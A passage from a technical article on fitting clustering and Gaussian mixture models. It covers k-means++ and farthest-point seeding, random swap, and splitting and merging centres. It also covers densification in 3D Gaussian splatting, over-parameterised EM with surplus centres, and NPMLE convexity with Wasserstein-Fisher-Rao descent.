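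k-means++ often misses a cluster when there are many. Suppose that 50 round clusters in the plane have variance 1 in each direction, that 49 of them have a centre, and that the nearest centre to the last cluster is in a neighbour 10 standard deviations away. A point in a covered cluster is at an average squared distance of 4 from its centre, so the 49 covered clusters have a combined weight of 196. The uncovered one has a weight of about 104. The last draw therefore misses it 65 per cent of the time, because the covered clusters hold 196 of the total weight of about 300.

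Using the fourth power of the distance instead of the square reduces that figure to about 12 per cent. Bamas, Nagarajan and Svensson study seeding with powers above 2 in *Analyzing Dα seeding for k-means*, following earlier experiments in which such powers led to lower distortion. The extreme version is the *farthest-point* rule, which always picks the data point farthest from its nearest centre. It almost never puts two centres in the same tight cluster, but it tends to choose outliers.

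Sieranoja's success rates show both effects:

| Data set | Random points | k-means++ | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, little overlap | 3% | 21% | 37% |
| S4, heavy overlap | 26% | 30% | 9% |
| A3, 50 clusters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DIM32, no overlap | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Unbalance | 0% | 51% | 22% |

Better starts work well with restarts, provided the start contains some randomness. On A3, the farthest-point rule with a random first centre finds all 50 clusters about once in 216 runs, and k-means++ does so about once in 8,700. Over the 11 data sets, 100 runs with the farthest-point rule leave about 1 per cent of the clusters without a centre, compared with 15 per cent for a single run from random points.

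On DIM32, the farthest-point rule put a centre in every cluster before k-means took its first step. In cases like this, the good result comes from the seeding, and k-means only adjusts the centres' positions. No seeding rule is best in every case, and Harris and de Amorim (2022), in *An extensive empirical comparison of k-means initialisation algorithms*, still described the choice of rule for a given setting as unclear.

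### How close a start has to be

Descent is reliable once each centre is near a different cluster. Suppose that the clusters are balls of radius r whose means are at least Δ apart, and that each centre starts within a distance a of its own cluster's mean. A data point is then at most r + a from its own centre and at least Δ − r − a from any other. If

$$a<\frac\Delta2-r,$$

every point goes to the right centre, and a single iteration of Lloyd's algorithm moves all the centres to their clusters' means.

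A guaranteed radius cannot be much larger than half the separation. For the clusters at −2, 0 and 2 with half-width 0.1, the formula allows errors of up to 0.9. Centres that start at −2.88, −1.12 and 0.88 have errors of 0.88, 1.12 and 1.12. The first two centres split the left cluster, and the third is assigned the other two clusters. One iteration moves the centres to −2.05, −1.95 and 1, which is the bad local minimum.

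Likelihood fitting behaves similarly. Jin and colleagues cite a result by Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu that, for two components, EM converges from a relatively large region around the true means if the components are far enough apart. Xu, Hsu and Maleki later extended this region to almost the whole space for two equally weighted components. With three or more components, no comparable result can hold, because bad local optima have their own regions of attraction.

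The half-separation condition is hard to meet by chance because every centre must satisfy it at once, each for a different cluster. With 15 equal clusters, a random start does so about three times in a million. The 3 per cent success rate on S1 shows that k-means succeeds from a far larger region than the guaranteed one. To start within the guaranteed region, Jin and colleagues suggest a first estimate by the *method of moments*, which computes the means from averages of products of the coordinates and needs no starting point.

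### Swapping, splitting and merging

A failed run can also be repaired. When there are as many centres as components, one-fit-many errors (one centre covering several components) and many-fit-one errors (several centres sharing one component) come in pairs. Moving a spare centre to where one is missing corrects both.

One formula gives the cost of removing the spare centre and the gain from adding one where it is missing. If two groups of points contain fractions $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the data and have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, replacing their two centres with one raises the distortion by

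$$\frac{p_ap_b}{p_a+p_b}\,\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2.$$

In the bad solution for the clusters at −2, 0 and 2, merging the two centres on the left raises the mean squared error by only 0.0008, while splitting the group around the centre at 1 lowers it by 0.667.

This suggests merging the two groups whose merger raises the loss least and splitting the group whose split lowers it most. The University of Toronto's *Local minima*, a lecture slide, describes a version that merges two nearby clusters and splits a big one at the same time. Doing both keeps the number of centres fixed, so the losses before and after are comparable.

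*Random swap* uses trial and error, without the diagnosis. In each trial described in *Avoiding Local Minima in Overlap-Based Clustering by Random Swap* (Wang, Li and Fränti, 2026), the algorithm moves a randomly chosen centre to a random data point and runs two iterations of k-means. It keeps the result if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous centres.

In the three-cluster example, a swap succeeds if it moves either of the two left centres to a point in the middle or right cluster. The choice of centre and the choice of point are each suitable with probability 2/3, so a trial succeeds with probability 4/9, and the repair takes 2.25 trials on average. With m equal clusters and one such pair of errors, the probability is 4/m² and the average is m²/4, or 625 trials for 50 clusters. That is far fewer than the restarts A3 would need, because a swap, unlike a restart, keeps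 the clusters that are already correct. The running-time bound that Wang and colleagues quote also grows with the square of the number of clusters, and in proportion to the number of data points.

In Sieranoja's comparison, random swap found every cluster in all 50 runs on S1 to S4, A3, Unbalance and Birch2. On Birch2, which has 100,000 points and 100 clusters, it took 103 seconds. Keeping the best of 100 farthest-point runs took 108 seconds and still missed 3.7 clusters on average. Random swap did badly on one large, high-dimensional set with very high overlap, where it missed 8.1 clusters, no fewer than a single run of k-means from random points. Repeated farthest-point starts missed only 2.1 on that set.

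Swaps also help when the update rule keeps centres from moving. Wang and colleagues study a version of k-means that gives less weight to points near the border between clusters. This makes the centres steadier, but border points no longer pull a spare centre into a neighbouring cluster. With swaps added, the algorithm missed about 0.1 clusters on average and converged within 3,000 swaps.

*A local search approximation algorithm for k-means clustering* proves that swapping centres in and out until no swap helps enough always gives a distortion within a factor of 9 + ε of the lowest, for any small ε. Local minima of plain k-means have no such limit. The loss is the same, but allowing swaps gives each solution many more neighbours, and a solution is a local optimum only if none of them is better. For the four-point rectangle, a swap that moves one centre to a corner is enough to leave the bad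 solution. The local optima that remain can still be several times worse than the best solution.

### Moving Gaussians in a gradient-trained model

*3D Gaussian splatting*, which Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses moves like these in large-scale gradient training. It represents a scene as up to several million Gaussians, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw the scene from a given camera position, the program projects the Gaussians onto the image and blends them front to back. Training compares the drawn image with a photograph and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent.

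The loss is the error in the image, not a likelihood, so no Gaussian has to account for a share of the data points. The theorems about one-fit-many and many-fit-one groups therefore do not apply. A similar difficulty still arises, because one large Gaussian may cover an area that needs several while others contribute almost nothing to any image.

Kerbl and colleagues start the Gaussians at points in the scene that an earlier program recovered from the photographs while working out the camera positions. During much of the training, they interrupt gradient descent every 100 steps to find Gaussians whose positions have large gradients. They copy the small ones, so that two Gaussians can cover an area that one didn't fill, and replace each large one with two that are smaller by a factor of 1.6. They also delete Gaussians that have become almost transparent.

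The test for large gradients works because it averages the size of the gradient over many images. Where descent has stalled, the gradients from different images may cancel, so their total is close to zero even though each is still large. Averaging their sizes avoids this cancellation, so the test can identify a Gaussian that is being fitted to several things at once.

These rules let the number of Gaussians grow, so part of their benefit may come from having more of them, a separate remedy that the next section takes up. A later variant by Kheradmand and colleagues (2024) caps the number and relocates Gaussians instead, which makes it closer to a swap. When a Gaussian's opacity falls below 0.005, the program moves it onto a more opaque one and adjusts the parameters of both so that the image barely changes. If the opaque Gaussian had opacity o and N Gaussians now share its place, each gets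 opacity

$$1-(1-o)^{1/N}.$$

For o = 0.75 and N = 2, this is 0.5. Each of the two layers lets through half the light, so together they let through a quarter, the same as the original layer. Because the copies start in the same position, the program also adds noise to their positions during training, which helps them move apart.

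## Why do extra centres and free weights help?

Besides choosing better starting positions or moving stranded centres, we can fit a larger model than the data require, either by estimating weights that are already known or by using more centres than there are components. This enlarges the search space but can remove bad local optima.

### Two components with known weights

*Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) studies the smallest case. The data come from two Gaussians with means θ and −θ and unequal weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The statistician knows the weights and that the means are mirror images, so only θ is left to estimate. The fitted model has its heavier centre at μ and its lighter one at −μ.

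When θ = 4 and EM starts with the heavy centre near −4, that centre stays there. Both centres are then at true means, but the centre with weight 0.7 is on the component that holds 0.3 of the data. The loss is 0.4 log(7/3), or about 0.34 nats, above the global minimum, and any small move of the centres raises it further, so this is a bad local minimum. It arises because the weights are fixed at unequal values. With equal weights, the swapped arrangement would be a second global minimum.

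If the components overlap, the positions are also wrong. For θ = 1 and the same weights, the heavy centre stops at about −0.89. Its excess weight gives it too much responsibility for points from the right-hand component, and these pull it to the right. Xu, Hsu and Maleki prove that this happens for every θ in one dimension if the larger weight is close enough to one half and the heavy centre starts at −θ or further left. When the weights are very unequal, the pull carries the heavy centre across zero to its correct side. For θ = 1, this requires the larger weight to be above about 0.77, and it works only because the model forces the two centres to be mirror images.

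Now suppose the statistician ignores the known weights, starts both at one half and lets EM estimate them. EM sets each weight to the centre's average responsibility. In the θ = 4 example, the first step gives a weight of about 0.3 to the centre that starts on the left and about 0.7 to the one on the right, so it no longer matters which centre starts on which side. Xu, Hsu and Maleki prove that, with unlimited data, EM then converges to the true means and weights from every start except those in which μ is perpendicular to θ. In one dimension the only exception is μ = 0.

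With free weights, the only local minima of the loss are its two global minima, which are relabellings of each other. The loss also has one saddle point, where both centres are at zero with equal weights. The old bad optimum is still a point in the larger space, but the loss there now slopes downhill in the direction that changes the weights.

The simulations drop the mirror-image constraint and also cover three and four components. Each run starts from random positions and succeeds if its final centres match the true means to within sampling error:

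| Data | Success with true weights fixed | Success with weights fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Two components, weights 0.52 and 0.48, N = 1,000 | 80% | 50% |
| Two components, weights 0.7 and 0.3, N = 1,000 | 50% | 80% |
| Two components, weights 0.9 and 0.1, N = 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| The same three mixtures, unlimited data | 50–51% | 100% |
| Three components on a line, N = 2,000 | 16% | 90% |
| Three components in a triangle, N = 2,000 | 17% | 100% |
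| Four components on a line, N = 2,000 | 15% | 96% |
| Four components in a trapezoid, N = 2,000 | 16% | 86% |

Most of the fixed-weight failures look like labelling errors. A random start puts two centres in the right order half the time and three centres one time in six, which is close to the success rates for two and three components. To test this, Xu, Hsu and Maleki ran fixed-weight EM from every assignment of the starting positions to the weights and kept the best result. This generally did at least as well as fitting the weights, but it takes k! runs for k centres, or about 3.6 million for ten, while fitting the weights takes one.

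The first row of the table is an exception. The true weights there are 0.52 and 0.48, and swapping them moves the solution by less than the sampling error. Fitting the weights therefore helps little, and estimating an extra quantity from 1,000 points adds error.

Letting the weights vary does not put a centre where one is missing. In the three-component example of Jin and colleagues, one centre covers the pair at −R and R, and the other two share the distant third component. If the weights can change, the first centre takes a weight of 2/3 and the other two share the remaining 1/3. For R = 3, this lowers the gap to the best loss only from 2.77 to 2.54 nats.

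### Covering every component

More centres make it less likely that a component starts without one. With k random starting centres and m equal clusters, the earlier formula for the average number of missed clusters becomes

$$m\left(1-\frac1m\right)^k\approx m\,e^{-k/m}.$$

For ten clusters:

| Centres k | Clusters without a starting centre, on average | Chance that every cluster has one |
|---|---|---|
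| 10 | 3.5 | 0.04% |
| 23 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 53 | 0.04 | 96% |

This is the coupon-collector problem from probability theory. Reducing the expected number of missed clusters to δ requires k to be about m log(m/δ), which is 53 for ten clusters and δ = 0.05. Five separate runs with ten centres each would use about as many centres in total, but the chance that at least one run starts with a centre in every cluster is only 0.2 per cent.

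EM with 32 centres succeeds with probability at most 0.0002 on the 32-component mixture that Jin and colleagues built to make random starts fail. With 207 centres, every component starts with at least one centre about 95 per cent of the time.

The number of starting centres needed depends on the weight of the smallest cluster as well as the number of clusters, so small clusters raise it. The Unbalance benchmark has eight clusters, five of which are sparse and share 500 of the 6,500 points. If each sparse cluster has 100 points, it takes about 300 starting centres to bring the expected number of missed clusters down to 0.05. Choosing starting points by distance, as k-means++ does, needs far fewer starting centres for such data.

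Surplus centres also make free weights more important. Suppose three centres fit two equal components, with two centres sharing one component. If every centre must have weight 1/3, the shared component gets a total weight of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The loss is then about 0.06 nats above the minimum, even with every centre at a true mean. If the weights are free, the two centres that share a component can split a weight of 1/2 between them, and the fit is exact.

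### Overfit, then prune

Practitioners had long started EM with too many centres and removed some later. *A Two-Round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures* (2000) gave the first proof that a version of this works, and *A Probabilistic Analysis of EM for Mixtures of Separated, Spherical Gaussians* (Dasgupta and Schulman, 2007) gives the full account.

They first show how training can fail without extra centres, using equal Gaussians far apart on a line. Suppose no centre starts in the first cluster, exactly one starts in the second, and at least one starts in the third. The first two clusters then permanently share one centre, similar to the earlier three-cluster example. The probability of such a start does not shrink as the number of clusters grows.

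Their algorithm avoids this in four steps:

1. Place l centres at random data points with equal weights, where l is somewhat larger than $\frac1{w_{\min}}\log m$ and $w_{\min}$ is the weight of the smallest component. Set each centre's variance from the distance to its nearest neighbour among the centres.
2. Run one step of EM.
3. Remove every centre whose weight has fallen below 1/(4l). Then choose m of the survivors by the farthest-point rule, measuring distance relative to the centres' standard deviations.
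4. Run one more step of EM.

When the dimension d is large, the squared distance between two points from the same Gaussian with variance σ² is about 2σ²d, so dividing it by 2d gives a good estimate of σ². This is why the proof requires each component to contribute at least two starting centres.

The usual way to prune is to remove centres with very little weight. Dasgupta and Schulman point out that this can leave two centres on the same component, both with substantial weight. The farthest-point rule picks only one of them, because after the first EM step the surviving centres lie close to their components' means, so two centres on one component are close together.

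With high probability, the final centres are almost as accurate as the averages you could compute if you knew which component each point came from. This requires the components to be separated by much more than $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations, and the dimension to be large compared with log m. Dasgupta and Schulman call the constants in the proof "astronomical". For ten equal components and 53 starting centres, the conditions require more than 6,000 dimensions and 366,000 samples.

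The theorem shows that overfitting followed by pruning can work, but the pruning step has to be designed separately and requires knowing m. The theorem leaves open whether descent on the loss alone could do the same.

### A guarantee for gradient EM

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) answered that question for well-separated components in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*. They gave the first proof that gradient EM or EM converges globally on mixtures of more than two components. The first version required the component means to be linearly independent, which rules out having more components than dimensions. An August 2026 revision replaces that version's three assumptions with a single one about separation.

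The data come from m round Gaussians with identity covariance and unknown weights. The k centres start at random data points with equal weights. Each iteration then does two things:

1. With the centres fixed, it finds nearly the best weights. The loss is convex in the weights, so a standard solver can do this.
2. With the weights fixed, it takes one small gradient step on the centres.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as the limit of ordinary gradient EM in which the weights train much faster than the centres. For components of similar weight, the theorem requires k of order m log m. The loss then converges to its minimum with high probability over the random start, in a number of steps polynomial in k, m, d and one over the target error.

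**The global phase.** The proof groups each centre with its nearest true mean. By the covering calculation, every true mean has at least one centre in its group. Let U be the sum of the squared distances from the centres to their groups' true means. U starts at around dk, since the squared distance from a data point to its component's mean is about d.

The main step is to show that moving every centre straight towards its group's true mean lowers the loss quickly. Components that are far apart barely affect each other, so each group can be treated as a separate problem in which several centres fit a single Gaussian. As the earlier section on one component showed, that problem has no bad optima. If E is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum and $\mu^*_{(i)}$ is the true mean nearest to centre i, the result is

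$$\sum_i\left\langle\nabla_{\mu_i}L,\;\mu_i-\mu^*_{(i)}\right\rangle\;\ge\;c\,E$$

for some constant c > 0, as long as E is not too small.

For very small gradient steps, the left side is half the rate at which U falls. So U must keep falling while the loss is more than ε above its minimum. Since U can't fall below zero, this can last at most a time proportional to dk/ε. With a missing centre, the argument fails at the start, because one group is empty and that component has no nearby centre to move towards it.

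**The local phase.** Close to the solution, the small influence of distant components is no longer negligible compared with E, so the proof needs a finer argument. It shows that a small loss forces three properties on every group: its total weight is close to the component's weight, its weighted average position is close to the true mean, and its centres have little weighted spread around that mean. Using these, Zhou and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient is at least a constant c times $E^{3/4}$. Small gradient steps lower E at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient, so

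$$\frac{dE}{dt}\le-c^2E^{3/2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E\le\frac4{c^4t^2}.$$

In the limit, every centre is either exactly at a true mean or has zero weight, so centres that don't reach a true mean drop out of the mixture without a pruning step. Several centres can also end up at the same true mean and share that component's weight.

Another theorem gives the same guarantee, with high probability, for a fixed finite sample. A sufficient sample size is polynomial in the same quantities and grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the target error.

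In the simulations, gradient EM with five centres failed to recover a five-component mixture, but runs with 10 and 15 centres recovered it. Zhou and colleagues then tried many combinations of m and k, with 35 random starts for each. The share of successful runs was low around k = m and rose with k, with the rise occurring roughly along the line k = m log m. In the failed run they plot, one centre settled between two components, although its weight was free to change. Other centres lost all their weight, both in that run and in a successful one with surplus centres.

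These simulations separate the effect of extra centres from that of free weights better than the theorems do. Jin and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for k = m with fixed equal weights, while Zhou and colleagues change both the number of centres and the treatment of the weights. The simulations fit the weights even when k = m and still fail, so the extra centres account for much of the improvement.

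The guarantee holds only if the separation is well above $\sqrt{dk}$ standard deviations, where $\sqrt{dk}$ is about 15 for ten dimensions and 23 centres. A later section is about whether such strong separation is necessary. The guarantee also requires the fitted and true covariances to both be the identity, so it doesn't cover components of unknown size or shape. The polynomials in the running time are not meant to be tight.

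The separate weight solver is probably the mildest restriction. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel, who build on this algorithm, replace the solver with ten EM updates of the weights per iteration and report stable results. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for standard EM, which updates weights and centres together.

### What surplus centres cost

Extra centres slow down the end of training. In the earlier example of two equally weighted centres on one unit Gaussian, moving the centres a small distance t each in opposite directions from the true mean raises the loss by only about t⁴/4. The increase is this small because the centres' average stays at the true mean and a slightly spread pair closely resembles a single Gaussian.

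Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel show that the same thing happens in larger mixtures. At a solution where every component has its own group of centres with the right total weight, the curvature is zero in exactly the directions that leave each group's weighted average unchanged. There are (k − m)d such directions when every centre has non-zero weight. With 23 centres on ten components in 16 dimensions, that is 208 of the 368 directions in which the centres can move.

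The exponent 3/4 in the local phase comes from the same geometry. If a loss is y⁴, its slope is 4y³, which is 4 times the loss to the power 3/4. Gradient descent therefore slows down as it approaches the solution, and the loss falls only as 1/t². With one centre on one Gaussian, the loss would fall by a constant factor per step.

As in the experiments by Redner and Walker, the density becomes accurate long before the centres do. After 100 EM steps, the two centres in the example are still about 0.07 from the true mean, but the loss is only 0.000006 nats above its minimum. If the groups are easy to tell apart, someone who needs the exact means can average the centres in each group, since the average converges fast.

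### One Gaussian and many centres

The global convergence result of Xu, Fazel and Du for a single true component holds for any number of centres with fixed weights, if the step size is small enough. Their bound on the loss falls as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Their proof tracks the loss, which falls at every step. The standard method, showing that every step brings the centres closer to the truth, fails because a step can move a surplus set of centres further away. For example, if one centre starts at the true mean, 0, and the other at 1, the first step moves the correct centre away from 0. The, centre at 1 is assigned most of the weight of the points on the right, so the centre at 0 moves left.

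The bound contains a factor of $e^{-16U}$, where U is now the sum of the squared distances from the starting centres to the true mean. Three centres that start on data points in two dimensions have a U of about 6, which makes the factor about $10^{-42}$. The bound is therefore useless for predicting running time, but it does rule out permanent traps.

The theorem cannot cover every starting point without an exponential factor. Xu, Fazel and Du give an example with three or more equally weighted centres. One starts $12\sqrt d$ from the true mean, another starts equally far away on the opposite side, and the rest start at the mean. The outer centres are responsible for almost none of the data, so at least one centre stays more than $10\sqrt d$ from the mean for $e^d/(30s)$ steps of size $s$. With step size 1, that is 16 million steps in 20 dimensions and about $10^{20}$ in 50.

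This is the plateau described earlier, not a new kind of local minimum, and starting the centres on data points is a sensible way to avoid it. Almost all points from a d-dimensional Gaussian lie about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, so these centres are very unlikely to start 12 times as far away. With this kind of start and nearly optimal weights, Zhou and colleagues replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one.

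### Long steps along the flat directions

The slow finish is a property of gradient descent with a fixed step size, and a different choice of step removes it. The *Polyak step* sets the step size to the excess loss divided by the squared size of the gradient. On the loss y⁴, this gives a step size of $y^4/(16y^6)=1/(16y^2)$, and the update is

$$y\;\leftarrow\;y-\frac1{16y^2}\cdot4y^3=\tfrac34\,y.$$

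Each Polyak step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, however flat the loss has become. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 16 of these steps. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1/4 takes about 500,000.

Polyak steps alone don't work for a mixture, because the loss also has steep directions. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the loss x² + y⁴. At y = 0.1 and with x close to zero, the Polyak step size is about 6. This suits y but multiplies any small error in x by about −11.5. A few ordinary gradient steps then shrink the error in x while hardly changing y. The method therefore alternates one long Polyak step with several short gradient steps. With 20 short steps after each long one, reducing y from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about 340 steps in total.

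For mixtures, x corresponds to the error in each group's average position and y to the spread of the centres within a group. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the loss is small enough and the groups have the right total weights, the alternating method converges at a nearly constant rate. When they fitted 20 centres to three components in five dimensions, gradient EM quickly corrected the group averages, but the spread within the groups fell slowly and made up most of the remaining loss. Adding a Polyak step after every 20 gradient steps cut the spread sharply.

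The method freezes the weights before the final phase, so any error in a group's total weight remains. The loss then levels off at a value proportional to the square of the relative error. The theory assumes unlimited data, which the experiments approximate with ten million samples. The Polyak step also needs the lowest possible value of the loss. This value is available in the experiments because they use synthetic data from a known mixture, but for real data it usually has to be estimated.

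Surplus centres often remain after a run of ordinary length. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted 20 centres to three components in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and counted the centres with a weight above 0.01 after 50 iterations of gradient EM. There were usually more than three, especially in low dimensions. Getting one centre per component therefore still requires merging the centres that ended up together, much as Dasgupta and Schulman's farthest-point step does.

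## Does the problem become convex with unlimited centres?

Maximum likelihood becomes a convex problem if we allow any number of centres and describe a fit by its mixing measure ρ, the distribution over centre positions, instead of a list of positions. A fit with k centres is the special case where ρ puts weight $w_j$ on each position $\mu_j$ and none elsewhere.

### Averaging measures instead of positions

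The fitted density at a point x is

$$p_\rho(x)=\int\varphi(x-y)\,\rho(dy),$$

which is linear in ρ. As with the mixture weights earlier, the loss of an average of two measures is therefore at most the average of their losses:

$$L\left(\tfrac12\rho_0+\tfrac12\rho_1\right)\le\tfrac12L(\rho_0)+\tfrac12L(\rho_1).$$

Take two data points, at −4 and 4, and two fits with equally weighted centres:

| Fit | Centres | Loss |
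|---|---|---|
| First | −4, 4 | 1.61 |
| Second | 3, −3 | 2.11 |
| Average of the two measures | −4, −3, 3, 4 | 1.83 |
| Average of the positions | −0.5, 0.5 | 7.72 |

Averaging the measures keeps all four centres at half their former weight, and the loss is below 1.86, the average of the first two losses. Averaging the positions moves both centres into the empty middle. The relabelling argument against convexity does not apply to measures, because relabelling the centres leaves the measure unchanged.

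However, the averaged measure has four centres, so it is not allowed when the limit is two. The loss is convex in ρ, but the set of measures with at most k centres is not convex. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures Using the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow* (Yan, Wang and Rigollet, 2023) identifies the non-convexity of this set as the main source of the computational difficulty.

### The best mixture of any size

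Kiefer and Wolfowitz proposed in 1956 to drop the limit on the number of centres and minimise the loss over all mixing measures ρ. Statisticians call the solution the *nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate*. The search includes continuous distributions, but Lindsay showed in 1983 that some solution has at most N centres, one per data point. The loss depends on ρ only through the N densities $p_\rho(X_1),\dots,p_\rho(X_N)$. The achievable lists of densities form a convex set in N dimensions. The best list lies on the boundary of this set, and every boundary point is a weighted average of at most N single-centre lists.

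The number of fitted centres is usually much smaller. For one-dimensional samples from a mixture whose means have light tails, Polyanskiy and Wu (2020) prove in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models* that this number is at most of order log N with high probability. *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models* (2026) extends the theory to any dimension for centres confined to a fixed cube. If the true mixture has finitely many components, the number of fitted centres stays bounded as the sample grows.

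Yan and colleagues left open whether the solution is unique in two or more dimensions. *Almost-sure uniqueness of the Gaussian location NPMLE* (Wang, 2026), developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra, proved that it is unique for almost every data set.

### A test for global optimality

Convexity also supplies a test that the finite problem lacks. Give a new centre at y a small weight ε and scale the existing weights by 1 − ε. The loss then changes at the rate $1-g_\rho(y)$ per unit of ε, where

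$$g_\rho(y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\varphi(X_i-y)}{p_\rho(X_i)}.$$

If $g_\rho(y)$ exceeds 1 anywhere, a new centre there lowers the loss. If it exceeds 1 nowhere, ρ is globally optimal. To see why, compare ρ with any other measure π. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$L(\rho)-L(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{p_\pi(X_i)}{p_\rho(X_i)}\le\log\int g_\rho\,d\pi\le\log\max_y g_\rho(y).$$

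The right side is zero when the maximum is 1, and otherwise it limits how far ρ's loss can be above the best loss. The average of $g_\rho$ over ρ is always 1, so at the optimum, where the maximum is also 1, $g_\rho$ equals 1 at every centre.

With data at −a and a and a single centre at 0, the function is $e^{-y^2/2}\cosh(ay)$. When a ≤ 1, it never exceeds 1, so the single centre fits better than any other mixture, however many centres that mixture has. When a > 1, the optimum has two centres at ±b, where $b=a\tanh(ab)$. For example, data at ±1.2 give centres at about ±1.00.

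The test also detects a bad local optimum. Put data points at −3, 3 and 30, with one centre at 0 that has weight 2/3 and two centres at 30 that share the rest. No small change to these three centres or their weights lowers the loss, which is 4.56. The function $g_\rho$ equals 1 at 0 and at 30, as it would at the optimum, but it is about 45 at −3 and 3. Giving 1 per cent of the weight to a new centre at 3 lowers the loss to 4.28. The global minimum is about 2.02.

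Several classical algorithms work this way. The 2026 paper *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* lists four, beginning with Böhning's 1985 vertex direction method. These algorithms generally find a high point of $g_\rho$, add a centre there and readjust the weights. The convex formulation removes the bad optima, but $g_\rho$ is a sum of N bumps, and finding its highest point to place a new centre is itself a non-convex problem. The number of grid points needed to find it grows exponentially with the dimension.

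### Moving a cloud of centres

Gradient descent on positions does not search for new places. With k centres of weight 1/k each, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mu_j}L=-\frac1k\nabla g_\rho(\mu_j),$$

so every centre climbs $g_\rho$ from where it stands, while $g_\rho$ changes with the fit. The same rule can move a continuous cloud of weight. Mathematicians call this motion a *Wasserstein gradient flow*: steepest descent when the cost of a move is the weight moved times the squared distance. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove for a broad class of losses that descent on k particles, in the limit of small steps, approaches such a flow as k grows.

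This flow can get stuck despite convexity in ρ. Convexity guarantees that blending in a better measure improves the fit, but this may require putting weight where there was none. The flow can only move existing weight uphill on $g_\rho$, so it stops when the slope is zero at every centre, even if $g_\rho$ is above 1 elsewhere.

Chizat and Bach prove that the limit is still a global minimum under three main conditions and some technical ones. The particles must have trainable weights (or an equivalent scaling property), the starting cloud must cover all positions, and the flow must converge. If adding weight at some position would lower the loss, the cloud already has particles nearby, and they gain weight. Chizat and Bach assume convergence rather than prove it, and they don't give a running time or a sufficient number of particles.

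Its examples are one-hidden-layer neural networks and the recovery of sharp spikes from a blurred signal. In an illustration with five spikes, descent failed with 6 particles and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

### Letting weight jump between centres

Yan and colleagues developed a version for Gaussian mixtures. Their *Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao* descent alternates between two updates with step size s:

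$$\mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j+s\,\nabla g_\rho(\mu_j),\qquad w_j\leftarrow w_j\left[1+s\,(g_\rho(\mu_j)-1)\right].$$

The second update recomputes $g_\rho$ at the new positions. Centres where $g_\rho$ exceeds 1 gain weight, and the others lose the same total amount, so weight can move between distant centres without crossing the space between them. With s = 1 and fixed positions, this is EM's update for the weights. A centre's speed in the position update does not depend on its weight, so a light centre does not stall as it does in ordinary gradient descent.

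In one test, they drew 1,500 points from three components at −1, 1 and 10. From random starts with three centres, EM ended at the bad optimum in 23 of 100 runs and gradient descent in 32. Their method, with 500 centres, came close to passing the optimality test in 20 trials. That comparison changes both the update rule and the number of centres, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. In ten dimensions, with equal numbers of centres, updating both positions and weights still gave a lower loss than updating either alone.

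Their 2023 theorem, like Chizat and Bach's, is conditional on convergence. If the starting distribution gives weight to every region of space, the steps are small and the iterates converge, then the limit is a global optimum. In *Convergence and global optimality of Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao descent for Gaussian mixtures*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the need to assume convergence by proving that, with small steps, the iterates converge for any data. They also found two ways in which related procedures fail.

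The first failure occurs in the practical algorithm, which starts its centres on randomly drawn data points. With three data points near the corners of a certain equilateral triangle, the probability of converging to a suboptimal solution tends to 1 as the number of centres grows. Centres that start on the same data point follow the same path, so adding more centres never produces more than three distinct paths. For the exact triangle, the final loss is only about 0.002 nats above the minimum. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence about large samples, where the starting points are far more varied.

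The second failure occurs when the weights of a cloud are fixed. On a slightly larger triangle, a cloud that starts as a smooth Gaussian leaves some of its weight in the middle, on a local peak of $g_\rho$. Three other peaks are about 2 per cent higher, but the weight on the lower peak can't reach them by moving uphill, whereas reweighting would remove it from that peak.

| What changes | Start | Guarantee |
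|---|---|---|
| Positions and weights | Cloud covering all space | Reaches the global optimum |
| Positions only | Cloud covering all space | Can end at a bad solution |
| Positions and weights | Any number of centres on data points | Can end at a bad solution |

### From a cloud to finitely many centres

A computer can track only finitely many centres, but enough of them, drawn from a distribution that covers all space, will bring the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum. This is because the outcome after a fixed number of iterations depends continuously on the starting measure, and with small steps further iterations never raise the loss. The convergence theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of centres. *Fast Spawn&Prune*, a 2026 paper on particle descent, describes the gap between the continuous flow and its finite version as a significant theoretical hurdle; some earlier global guarantees,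 for example, need exponentially many starting particles. The paper addresses the gap by creating and deleting particles during training.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem for well-separated Gaussians, described in the previous section, does give an explicit number of centres. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (Li, Zhang and Bing, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for a different model, without requiring separation. Each component predicts a yes-or-no outcome using its own coefficients, which must lie within a ball. Each round of training moves the centres by gradient steps and then finds the best weights exactly. On any fixed data set, once the number of centres passes a finite threshold, the gap to the best loss after t rounds falls at least as fast as 1/t. The threshold depends on the data, so the theorem doesn't specify how many centres to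 use.

Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *Certified Algorithms for Gaussian Location Mixture NPMLEs via Discretized Gradient Flows*, avoid moving centres altogether. They start with weight spread evenly over a ball that contains the data and change only the weights, in continuous time. For any measure π,

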